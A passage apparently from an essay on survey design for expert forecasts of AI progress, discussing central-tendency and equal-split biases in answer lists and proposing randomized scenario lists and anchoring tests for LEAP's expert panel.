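| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
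| Much slower | 4.8% |

"Current speed" was the middle option and also meant no change, so a cautious person had two reasons to choose it. It still came second to "somewhat slower". Respondents also didn't avoid both ends equally, since more than three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". The same survey asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research. The middle answer was "about the same", but 70% wanted the research to have a higher priority than it does.

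These results rule out a preference for the middle strong enough to decide every question, but a weaker one is still possible. If 15% of researchers would have chosen "current speed" on its merits, the list would have added 12 points, about as much as a middle answer adds in many opinion polls. "Current speed" was also the median answer, because 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster. Reporting only the median would make researchers look more content with the current speed than they were.

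In another question, Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance", the middle category. People who had no idea might well have chosen it. But a group divided between believers and skeptics could have the same median, so researchers would need to look at the full distribution of answers.

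### Designs that could measure the effect

Changing the order of the answers works well for products but helps little with scenarios. Reversing a list of slow, moderate and rapid leaves moderate in the middle, and shuffling it would confuse people. Researchers should vary the range of scenarios instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The lowest, "Progress stalls", would be a suitable addition. In it, AI capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025. That looks much less plausible after the advances of 2026, so a new survey would need to have the stall begin later.

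Researchers could randomly give each expert one of three lists of scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid progress; the same list with stagnation added; or the same list without rapid progress. Each expert would give the probability that each scenario will be the best match, and researchers would compare the total for moderate or faster progress across the lists. Adding stagnation should lower only the probability of "slow", which was previously the closest match for stagnation. Removing "rapid" should move its probability to "moderate". The total should therefore be the same for all three lists.

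The table assumes that the experts' true average for moderate or faster progress is 60% and that w is 0.2, as in the earlier illustration.

| Scenarios listed | No effect of the list | Pull toward an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Stall, slow, moderate | 60% | 54.7% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 60% | 61.3% |
| Stall, slow, moderate, rapid | 60% | 58% |

A preference for the middle would also lower the total in the first row and raise it in the second. To tell the two biases apart, researchers could ask another group an open numeric question and sort the answers into scenarios afterward. For example, they could ask for the longest software job, in hours of skilled human work, that AI will be able to do reliably by 2030. If about half of these answers fell in the moderate range, a pull toward an equal split would give "moderate" less than half on the three-scenario list, and a preference for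 the middle would give it more than half. The scenarios would have to cover only software, because hours of software work can't be converted into a forecast about robots.

LEAP's panel of 339 experts is large enough for a basic version of this test. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting the 6.7-point difference between the first two rows with 80% power takes about 140 people per group, so the panel would be enough for two lists but not three. Testing more lists or detecting smaller effects would require the public sample or experts from several panels. Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP would include tests of framing, and invited suggestions for them.

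It would be simpler to ask about beliefs and predicted votes separately. titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The survey could then ask how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice, or what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid. The institute would learn what each expert believes and could still score the answers about the panel. Tereick agreed that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped. Another commenter suggested asking separately about current capabilities, to show whether two experts disagree about the future or only about the present. Murphy replied that the team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys have drawbacks.

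Open numeric questions avoid listed categories, but any number in the question can still act as an anchor. Before LEAP's experts forecast how much of Americans' work time would involve generative AI in 2030, Murphy and colleagues showed them a baseline of 2%. The experts' median forecast was 18%, nine times that baseline. A later version of the study behind the baseline implied about 4.1%. Experts who were multiplying the baseline might have answered about 37% if they had seen the newer figure, while experts with a definite level in mind would still have answered 18%. Showing the baseline to only half of the respondents would reveal how much it affects their forecasts.
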